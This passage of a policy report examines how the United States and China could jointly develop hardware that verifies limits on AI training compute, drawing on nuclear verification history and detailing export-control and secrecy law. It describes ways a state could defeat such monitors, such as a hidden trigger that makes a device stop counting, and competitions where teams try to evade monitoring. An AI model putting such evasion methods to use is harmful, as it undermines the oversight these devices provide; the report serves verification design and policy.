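| Agreed requirements | Negotiate the claims the device must support and the attacks it must survive | Which kinds of cheating the other side fears and which data it most wants to protect | Whether anyone can build the device |
| Parallel prototypes | Each builds its own device to the same requirements, and both run the same tests | How well the other device performs, but not how it works | Whether the other device has a backdoor |
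| Exchanged attack teams | Each tries to break the other's prototype | Weaknesses in the other device and some of the other side's methods of attack | Whether the visitors held back their best attack |
| Laboratory in a third state | Engineers from both sides experiment on the same equipment | How skilled the other engineers are and what they already know | Whether the host is spying for someone |
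| One shared design | Make every design decision together | Every detail of the device, including its weak points | Whether the factory makes what the engineers designed |

Governments that distrust each other could still manage the first two forms. A 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress separately. Suppose an American and a Chinese prototype measure the same 50 training runs, whose true sizes both sides know. If the Chinese device gets six wrong, and all six runs had stopped and restarted, its designers have found a flaw. The Americans also learn that the flaw exists, but they learn nothing about the device's circuits.

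Attack teams reveal more about both sides. For example, if the visiting team ignores the sensor mesh and goes straight for the cooling pipe, the hosts will guess that the team has opened a similar enclosure before.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet scientists tested verification equipment together in 1988 to help settle a long dispute about underground nuclear tests. The 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests because checking them would have required intrusive inspections. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, recommends the episode as an example for people designing limits on AI.

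In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years. Many American officials suspected that the Soviets were exceeding the limit and doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough to be sure.

Differences in rock made it hard to estimate the size of Soviet tests. Seismologists estimated a test's size from the magnitude of its seismic waves, which rises by roughly 0.75 when the explosion is ten times larger. Waves from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lost less strength as they traveled than waves from the American site in Nevada. If this added 0.3 to the magnitude, an uncorrected estimate would be too high by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 375 kilotons.

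The Americans wanted to measure explosions on site by lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and an instrument at the surface sends electrical pulses down it and times their return to measure how much is left. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. A cable that close can also pick up signals that reveal something about the bomb's design, so the hosts needed a way to block them.

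Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol that allowed both methods for larger tests. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September, and it came into force that December.

The experiment was only part of the reason, since the Cold War was ending anyway. The protocol also got little use, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. But the scientists who met at the two sites stayed in touch. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has traced much of the later cooperation between American and Russian weapons scientists to those meetings.

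The United States and China could run a similar experiment with data centres. Each would bring its own monitoring device to the other's site and measure one agreed training run. For example, 1,000 chips running for a week could perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 6% of the treaty limit in the earlier example. The host could train a model that it was willing to publish. The results would show whether the devices were accurate, but they would be weak evidence about cheating, because a host could behave honestly during the test and still cheat later.

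### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Both countries benefited if neither had an accidental explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

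The Soviets could build their own locks from the idea, so they didn't have to worry about an American backdoor. But when the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials suspected that American-made locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons, *The New York Times* reported in 2007.

The United States and China could exchange ideas for enclosures in the same way, but that would not be enough for a treaty. Unlike the Soviet Union, which wanted its locks to work, a Prover that intends to cheat wants its monitoring devices to fail. The Verifier therefore needs evidence about the finished device as well as the idea behind it.

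### The nuclear laboratory exchanges with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists have worked on verification together before. In the mid-1990s Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They discussed how to monitor a nuclear test ban and how to guard and track nuclear material. In July 1998, at a nuclear research institute near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

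The exchanges ended the following year. In May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake. The same month, a committee of the House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. China denied it, and scholars at Stanford University argued that the report contained serious errors. Los Alamos had already dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, on suspicion of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information.

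Some cooperation on nuclear security resumed in the 2000s, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing. But the laboratories had lost years of joint work over accusations mostly about espionage outside the exchange programme.

A joint AI programme could reduce its exposure by choosing staff who have no access to secret AI models or weapons work. This would leave out some of the best engineers, but investigators would have less reason to suspect everyone in the programme when a secret leaked elsewhere.

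### Four risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could harm a country:

1. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, since some safety techniques also make models more capable.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack computer networks could require details of each country's own networks.
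4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do damage, such as planting a backdoor in shared equipment.

They assessed four areas of research for these risks and judged that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and on shared safety protocols than on testing AI models or building shared infrastructure.

The first two risks are fairly low for verification because it mostly confirms a claim whose details the owner already knows. Nobody learns how to train a better model from a device that counts operations. The two sides can also limit in advance what the device reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

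The third risk is harder to avoid. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of existing AI hardware to design a monitor for it, and an inspector who comes to count chips will also see the site's locks and cameras. Some of these secrets would be safe if the monitor worked with any AI chip.

A backdoor is the greatest danger for a treaty device. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could use joint development to plant a "verification backdoor" and later pretend to comply. For example, its engineers might make the device stop counting whenever the chips receive a certain pattern of data. The state could then use that pattern in its own data centres, and the device's reports would look normal.

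The proposed remedy is to develop the whole system in the open and pay large rewards for finding flaws. As with other public designs, this would work better for firmware and chip logic than for enclosures.

The comparison is a matter of judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. They all list affiliations in North America or Europe. Chinese researchers might rank the risks differently, perhaps giving more weight to a foreign state's ability to shut down their chips.

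### A new design made together

Aarne and Petrie recommend justifying every design choice in detail. If both sides create a new design together, this justification becomes part of the design work, and Aarne and Petrie think the engineers could converge on options that worry neither side. Both sides could also agree from the start on which attacks the device must survive.

When American and Chinese engineers design a sealed enclosure together, each team can question the other's choices. An advanced AI chip gives off about a kilowatt of heat, so coolant has to pass through the casing, and each opening is a possible route for a probe. The Americans might want the pipe to enter at a corner, for example, while the Chinese prefer the centre. Each team would then have to show how its choice affects the chip's temperature and the coverage of the sensors. If the corner were worse on both counts and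 the Americans still insisted on it, the Chinese would have good reason to be suspicious. If they had instead received a finished enclosure, they might have assumed that the corner was cheaper to manufacture.

The method can fail, because a clever saboteur would push for a choice that has a respectable technical reason. It works best when both teams are about equally skilled, since a weaker team may accept a bad argument. The engineers also need to record the options they rejected, because the staff will change over several years.

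Aarne and Petrie see the secure enclosure as the main candidate for a new design. They do not think every part needs one, and engineers could probably adapt existing firmware and chip logic and check them afterwards.

Limiting joint work to the enclosure would also reduce technology transfer. A guarantee processor has to handle data at the speed of an AI chip's links, and engineers who learn to build such circuits could use them in AI clusters. A casing with sensors is less useful to a country that wants faster chips. However, both governments would know exactly where the casing was weakest, so each would have to assume the other was working on an attack.

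If the United States and China design the device together, other countries, such as India or France, could suspect that the two have agreed on a backdoor for use against everyone else. Publishing the design would help, as would including engineers from those countries in the project.

### What Chinese and American researchers have proposed

The most direct joint statement so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors that the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published on 24 November 2026. It examines what past cooperation between the two countries suggests about AI, then considers how to turn AI governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". In the monitored data centre, for instance, a goal such as preventing dangerous training runs has to become a claim like "no model trained here used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations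 in these 90 days".

They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking such claims, and regard the three as complementary. A device inside a data centre would presumably be infrastructure-based. The two governments could combine approaches, so that a weakness in any one approach would matter less.

The paper also covers research and development that both countries could trust. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further research and testing before anyone can identify arrangements acceptable to both sides. They want public authorities and companies involved. They aim to support dialogue and mutual learning now, in case more capable AI later requires more ambitious measures. These modest conclusions fit the lighter forms of joint work better than an immediate start on a shared chip.

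Some Chinese scholars also want this kind of cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in a *Foreign Policy* article that talks cannot end strategic competition but can help the two countries manage shared risks and build technical confidence. Her center translated the article into Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") (Xiao, 2026).

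Her colleague Dong Ting addresses the technology more directly in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favouring tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. She points out that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights (the numbers that training produces). An American engineer could accept much of this as a first draft of the requirements for a monitoring device.

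Agreeing on terminology can take years. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the US") by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Each side has published three reports on terminology. Two engineering teams would face the same problem with a word like "training", which the device's firmware has to define exactly.

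These proposals come from a small group of people. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both the November paper and the one by Bucknall and colleagues, and Lu Chuanying contributed to both the November paper and the Tsinghua report. Their agreement shows that experts from the two countries can work together, but it is weak evidence about what either government would accept.

### Why many people doubt it would work

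Former American negotiators are more pessimistic than the experts in unofficial talks. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel reports that he asked both groups to rate the value and feasibility of twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair open-source software, a better than even chance of productive dialogue. Developing verification hardware jointly would require far more trust than either.

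Kimmel also thinks Beijing may see proposals to limit AI as a covert way to contain China's rise. China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and in nuclear weapons it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up in AI.

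China may also see less need for a limit. Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less computing power and think AI that can rapidly improve itself is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree and worry more about political and social stability, though they have begun to take AI cyberattacks seriously. A monitoring device that only counts operations would address an American fear more than a Chinese one. China might be more interested if the agreed requirements also covered something it wanted, such as proof that the device cannot be used to disable a chip remotely.

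American sceptics fear giving away an advantage. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, urged Trump not to trade US leverage on technology for "tactical stability". On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Given these concerns, a proposal to let Chinese engineers work on hardware for American data centres would meet strong opposition, even if the hardware contained nothing secret.

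David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right about today's technology, but that is more a reason to research verification than a reason not to. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing the same week that the US and China should build up their dialogue on AI.

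An unrelated crisis could halt even a project that both governments want. China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel describes similar setbacks after the Belgrade bombing and after a 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese jet. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call on the hotline set up for such crises.

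That makes four crises in the 25 years from 1999 to 2023, or about one every six years. If they came at random at that rate, a project lasting 52 months, like the example competition for an enclosure, would have about an even chance of hitting at least one. Kimmel chose these cases as examples, so the estimate is very rough, but a planner should expect an interruption. Each side could keep a full copy of the designs, test data and samples so it could carry on alone and rejoin later.

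China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research cooperation between the two countries intensified during Trump's second term even as cooperation on policy broke down. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But writing papers together is much less sensitive than building equipment for each other's data centres, as the nuclear laboratories found in 1999.

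### The American programme that IFP recommends

A 2026 report from IFP, the think tank that published Ammann and Dalrymple's proposal, recommends that the United States start domestically. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would decide which claims the technology must support and by when, give grants, and lend equipment to developers. IFP estimates that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

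Hardware is a large part of the expense. A rack of advanced AI chips can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants companies to donate equipment for shared testbeds where developers can tamper with and break their prototypes. The consortium would also organise a complete pilot data centre, where intelligence agencies would try to deceive the verification system.

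One recommendation for joint work is a competition with mock treaties. Each team gets a small cluster of AI chips, a research budget and permission to install its own monitoring equipment. The teams agree on limits to their computing and win prizes for breaking the limits without being caught or for proving that another team broke them. Each team therefore has to try to evade monitoring while also trying to catch the others, as a state would under a real treaty.

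IFP suggests that national AI institutes, such as those of the United States and Britain, could enter the competition along with companies and others. It does not name a Chinese team, but including one would make the exercise far more realistic. The exercise could begin with a cluster of Chinese chips in China, and participants could exchange only the monitoring reports. The organisers would learn how a Chinese team cheats when the stakes are low, though the team would probably save its best methods.

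IFP recommends using the current official dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build up their technical capacity together. But in the same report, IFP calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks could help extend the American lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would make it easier for the United States to be cautious, but a Chinese official would more likely see the report as confirmation that safety talks are a means of containment.

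IFP also cites Project Vela, the American programme that built satellites to detect secret nuclear explosions after the 1963 treaty. Vela worked without Soviet help because an explosion is visible from space. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating, so an American programme would eventually need Chinese engineers to examine the devices it developed.

### A laboratory in a third country

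Engineers who cannot easily work in each other's countries could work together in a third country. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they joined ten other countries in founding the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists studied energy, population and the environment. The Reagan administration withdrew government support in the early 1980s, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body, took over the US membership and the institute survived. A laboratory for AI verification could likewise have universities as members, so that one government's departure would not close it.

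The United Nations would be a more obvious host for a joint laboratory, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that Chinese and American policy statements differ on the UN's role in AI. The two governments might more easily agree on a small country that gets along with both.

Singapore is a plausible choice. It has close ties to both countries, and in 2025 it hosted AI safety researchers from both, who helped draw up a list of research priorities. Its AI Verify Foundation produced Moonshot, a tool for testing AI models, which several national AI institutes have used in a joint exercise. But Singapore would have to overcome American suspicion about smuggled chips. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the supply of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

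A modest laboratory would not be very expensive. Two racks of American chips at $3 million each and 20 staff at $300,000 a year for three years would cost $24 million, excluding the building and any Chinese chips. Finding the staff might be harder than raising the money, since 20 people would be two-fifths of the people IFP counts in the field. Bringing in the American chips might require an export licence, which Washington could refuse or later revoke.

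The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG, so neither government should assume that a laboratory is neutral because its host country is. The host should not keep the only copy of anything. Each government could bring its own instruments and record every experiment independently, and the two could keep the samples in joint custody. The host would provide the building and the guards, and both governments would have to assume that its intelligence service was listening.

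## Clearing each path with export-control and secrecy law

An American laboratory can usually post an unclassified design on a public website, where engineers in Beijing can read it, but it may need a government licence to email the same design only to those engineers. Export-control law therefore restricts open development much less than it restricts private exchanges. Classified work must also satisfy secrecy rules.

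A planner can ask the same questions about every file, meeting and device:

1. What will change hands: a document, source code, a finished device, advice or computing time?
2. Who will receive it, and who owns the organisation they work for?
3. Is it already public, or do its authors intend to publish it?
4. Which control list covers it, if any?
5. Does this recipient need a licence, and does an exception apply?

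### Published designs and unpublished research

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules for civilian products that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. They cover goods, software and "technology" (information for developing, producing or using a product), so exporting a drawing can require a licence, just as exporting a chip can.

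Under BIS's *Part 734*, unclassified technology and most software fall outside the EAR once they are publicly available with no limits on sharing them further. Posting them on a free website or presenting them at an open conference qualifies, but a download page for approved laboratories does not. After publication, the developers can also send the file directly to a Chinese laboratory, even one on a BIS blacklist, because the blacklist restricts only items that the EAR cover.

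The exemption applies only to what the developers published. Suppose a Chinese engineer phones to ask why the sensor mesh has a gap near the cooling pipe. BIS counts a conversation as a release of technology, so the answer may need a licence even though the published drawing did not. The developers could avoid the problem by posting their answers publicly too.

Joint development mostly takes place before publication, when the exemption for *fundamental research* matters more. It covers results that researchers would ordinarily publish, as long as they intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The wording of a grant can decide whether a project qualifies. According to BIS, a general reminder to obey export law does not affect the exemption. But if the grant lets the government forbid publication or bar foreigners from the project,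 the researchers lose the exemption until they have met those conditions and are free to publish.

This complicates the earlier suggestion to hold back details of the enclosure until friendly attackers have tested it. During that delay, the drawings would probably not count as intended for publication, so the developers might need a licence to give them to a Chinese attack team.

The exemption also covers only the results of the research. If Nvidia lends a university a confidential manual, the manual stays subject to the EAR even if the university publishes everything it learns.

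An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows unpublished source code to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as a *deemed export* to China. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who has moved from Chinese to Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian. Letting a foreign national look at equipment can also count as an export if it reveals controlled technology. Letting a Chinese inspector walk past a sealed cabinet would not require a licence, but letting the inspector watch engineers take it apart might.

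A separate exemption lets engineers share certain technology, including much encryption technology, to write a standard that they intend to publish. They could use it to standardize the format of a device's reports or the way it signs them. It would not cover the more sensitive details of an AI chip, because apart from encryption and some satellite technology, it applies only to lightly controlled items.

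### Encryption code

A guarantee processor encrypts and signs data, so extra rules apply to its code. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires a licence to export listed encryption items anywhere except Canada, although most items qualify for an exception called ENC. Published source code is outside the EAR, but the developers must email BIS its web address if it uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means algorithms that are neither published nor adopted by a recognised standards body.

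The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives the same test. However, BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* appears to call for the email for all public encryption source code. Sending an email takes little effort, so the developers should do it anyway. The same guidance warns that a product does not become public just because it contains public code. A monitoring device built on OpenTitan would therefore need its own assessment before anyone shipped it.

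The rules for sharing unpublished code depend on who receives it. According to BIS, ENC lets American companies share encryption items with their own foreign employees for internal work without a prior government review. This could cover a Chinese engineer at Nvidia, but not a visitor from a Chinese laboratory. Another part of ENC generally lets a company send its source code to a university in China after submitting the code to BIS and waiting 30 days. Sending the code to a government research institute there would require a licence.

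### AI chips and data centres

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips and their associated software and technology to China. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials to refuse such applications by default, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales loosened this policy for some chips, but permission to sell a chip doesn't extend to explaining how it works.

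On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A data centre that starts providing such access later must also get permission. The rule also covers associated software and technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

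BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If each chip in the monitored data centre performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The limit is then 750 chips, so an experiment in a third country that let a Chinese company use 1,000 of them would need a licence.

A smaller joint laboratory might stay under the limit. Two racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, at about 40,000 units a chip, total nearly 6 million units. But if the laboratory were in Singapore, its American chips would probably still need a licence, because the same rule extended that requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. An organisation headquartered in the United States could avoid the requirement if the parties filed monthly reports.

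The meaning of "access" is less clear. The rule doesn't define "remote access", and BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese engineers who choose a test job and run it are probably using the chips in the ordinary sense, but those who only read a monitor's reports are not. The rule also refers to companies, so it is unclear whether it covers a Chinese ministry or university. A planner can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

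The rule could affect even a guarantee processor that cannot train anything. Chip factories must presume that certain logic chips made with advanced processes are restricted AI chips. The November rule removed two ways of rebutting this presumption for designers in China and several other countries, so those designers generally need US approval. A Chinese team that wanted a Taiwanese factory to make its guarantee processor could need that approval, and might have to use an older, slower process instead.

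Another rule would restrict Americans who wanted to help a Chinese factory make the processor. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, US persons anywhere in the world have needed permission since October 2022 to support Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, even if nothing they supply falls under the EAR. Sending the finished devices to China could also be difficult, because US rules restrict equipment for Chinese supercomputers and 10,000 AI chips in one building would probably qualify as a supercomputer.

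### Blacklisted organisations

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for items they could otherwise receive freely. The list includes some obvious partners for this work. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, and China's nuclear weapons academy has been on the list since 1997, when it still had exchanges with American laboratories.

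Checking the list may soon not be enough, because the Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to foreign organisations at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so a laboratory owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would be covered. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, when the current US-China trade truce also expires. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that BIS can bring it back without further notice. A programme that began in January could therefore lose a partner within weeks if a dispute about rare earths led BIS to restore the rule.

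Bucknall and colleagues describe how academics already check their collaborators' names against sanctions lists and look for military links. They add that few existing procedures deal with the details of a particular technology. A collaborator who passes these checks can therefore still be sent restricted technical information.

### Arms rules, classification and secret patents

The State Department controls weapons and related technology under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An ordinary monitor for civilian data centres probably wouldn't be on the ITAR munitions list. But the list includes classified articles and can include new electronics that the Pentagon paid to develop. If DARPA funded a guarantee processor, the contract should state that the device is for both civil and military use, which normally keeps it off that part of the list. The developers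 can also ask the State Department for a formal ruling on whether the list covers the device.

The ITAR make it harder to rely on openness. Their research exemption covers accredited American universities but not private engineering firms, and posting a controlled file online without permission can be a violation. US law has also suspended arms exports to China since 1990, though the president can grant waivers. A mistake at this stage could rule out joint development.

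Under Executive Order 13526, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it can't simply classify a design that a private team created without government money or secrets. But if a cleared American team breaks the enclosure with a classified laser technique, the agency would have to declassify its description of the flaw before the developers could publish it, or formally decide to disclose it to China. The programme should agree on that procedure before the first test.

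Patent applications are the exception for private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous, even if the government had no part in the invention. In 1978 the office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, then withdrew it after he protested. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. A team that doesn't want a patent can avoid the risk by publishing without applying.

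### Chinese law

A joint project needs more than an American licence, because Chinese engineers need permission under Chinese law to share their own work. Chinese law is also less clear than American law about published material.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technical secrets as well as military ones. A researcher cannot always tell what is secret. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison after he bought a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. His supporters said the authorities had classified the data only after the sale. A Chinese partner would therefore want written confirmation from the secrecy authorities that the threat model and the test results are not secret.

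China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use items and related technical data. Like the American rules, it can apply when a Chinese citizen gives something to a foreigner without sending it abroad. It has no general exemption for published information, though a 2025 notice on rare-earth technology exempted material already in the public domain. In 2020, China also added the design of cryptographic chips to a separate catalogue of restricted technologies. Chinese engineers might therefore need permission to contribute circuits to a guarantee processor, even if an American team could publish similar circuits freely.

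China's Cryptography Law divides encryption into types that protect state secrets and "commercial" cryptography for everything else. Commercial products may still need an import or export licence. An American algorithm would not be acceptable for protecting secrets in a Chinese military data centre, but it might be acceptable for the second signature on a report.

Under the Data Security Law, organisations need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The definition depends on lists that ministries and regions draw up. A regulator might object to the export of two years of hourly yes-or-no records from a monitor on China's largest AI cluster, even if a single record seems harmless. The report format should be settled with that regulator before anyone designs the firmware.

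China's 2021 rules on software flaws could cause the most awkward conflict. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may tell the foreign maker of a product about an unpublished flaw, but not other foreign organisations. If a Chinese laboratory found a flaw in a jointly made device, telling the American government and independent auditors straight away, as a treaty might require, could break Chinese law.

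### British rules

British rules matter because ARIA commissioned the FlexHEG study and might fund a device. Britain controls exports of listed dual-use technology, including electronic transfers, but exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The British definition of research is narrower than the American one because it excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. A study of how materials crack might qualify for the exemption, but developing a prototype enclosure probably would not.

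First publication is also a grey area, because putting a controlled file online makes it available abroad before it is public. Files that are already public can be shared freely. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to submit a paper on bird flu to a journal. An appeal court later set aside the ruling without deciding whether he had needed one. The case arose under the EU regulation on which British law is still based. A British team with a listed design should ask the government before it uploads anything.

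Britain has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule. A Chinese researcher in Cambridge may need security clearance for a sensitive subject, but explaining a drawing to that researcher is not usually an export. If the researcher then takes the drawing to Shanghai, that is an export.

The government can also intervene in a deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Beijing company. ARIA's contract would add its own terms on ownership and publication, which a planner should settle before a Chinese partner joins.

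American rules can also apply to work done in Britain. Foreign products that contain little controlled American content are normally exempt, but BIS makes no such exemption for foreign encryption technology that incorporates any controlled American encryption technology. A British team could avoid this restriction by limiting any American designs it uses to published ones.

### Three documents and a Chinese laboratory

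Suppose a programme has three unclassified documents: the guarantee processor's source code, a drawing of the enclosure, and an AI chip's confidential interface manual. The Pentagon paid for none of them. The programme can publish each document worldwide or send it only to a Chinese university that is not on any US list.

| | Guarantee processor's source code | Enclosure drawing | AI chip's interface manual |
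|---|---|---|---|
| US team publishes it | No licence; perhaps an email to BIS | No licence | No licence if the chipmaker itself publishes it |
| US team sends it privately | Exception ENC probably applies after a 30-day wait | Probably no licence for an ordinary casing; perhaps one if it blocks stray signals | Likely to need a licence if it reveals how to design the chip |
| Chinese team wrote it | May need permission as cryptographic chip technology | Needs a check for secrets and listed technology | Depends on the chip, its owner and any military use |
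| British team wrote it | Ask before first publication if the code is on the control list | Probably simple for an ordinary casing | Chipmaker's consent, then a check of the control list |

Once the team publishes the source code, it can send the same files to the university without waiting. If it wants private comments before publishing, it should probably submit the code for the ENC exception. It could instead argue that the code comes from fundamental research, but this carries some risk because the encryption rules refer only to code that is already public. It is also unclear whether the text that describes a chip's circuits is "software", which is subject to the encryption rules on publication, or "technology", which is not. An email to BIS would deal with either case.

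The enclosure drawing could be controlled even though a box with sensors does no encryption, because the control list also covers communications cables that detect tapping and equipment designed to suppress stray electromagnetic signals. An engineer who adds shielding to stop the device leaking secrets may unknowingly move it onto the list, so the team should check the drawing again after each major change.

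The manual is the hardest item to classify under the EAR, because someone would have to read it page by page. The EAR mainly control technology for developing or producing advanced chips, so a manual that only explains how to install and run one may not need a licence. But a monitor's designers would want further details, such as the exact format of the data on the chip's links, and a competitor could use some of these to build a compatible chip.

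Publishing the manual would remove the problem, but only the chipmaker can lawfully do so. An engineer who leaked it could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. The EAR's definition of "published" doesn't address stolen documents, so the university could not safely assume that a leaked copy was exempt. The chipmaker could instead write and publish a shorter manual for monitor designers.

### The Pax Silica declaration

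America's partners are also tightening their protection of AI technology. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. At its launch in December 2025, members promised to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025).

On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration's definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include goods, software, knowledge and components essential to the AI supply chain, if their theft or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage.

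The declaration creates no licence requirement and does not name China, but it reaffirms that the signatories will cooperate in enforcing their own policies. It also sets up working groups, including a proposed one on AI security and resilience. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, from Israel National News, describes preventing leaks of sensitive technical knowledge as a central aim.

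A monitoring device might or might not meet the definition. A plain casing gives China little advantage, but the manual for an American AI chip might give it a lot. A transfer licensed by all the governments concerned would not be theft or an "unauthorized transfer", though officials could still object to the recipient. The proposed security group could settle this by agreeing on a list of verification items that members may share.

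That would be especially useful for British funding and for a joint laboratory in Singapore, since both countries signed. It might also soften Beijing's view of the group. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

### Opening a lawful channel

A licence is the quickest way to begin. The developers would apply to BIS for permission to share specific documents with named Chinese engineers, for example the enclosure drawings but not the chip manual. BIS could add conditions, such as a ban on using the drawings for any other product. Licences usually last four years, so one issued at the start of the 52-month enclosure competition would expire four months before the end.

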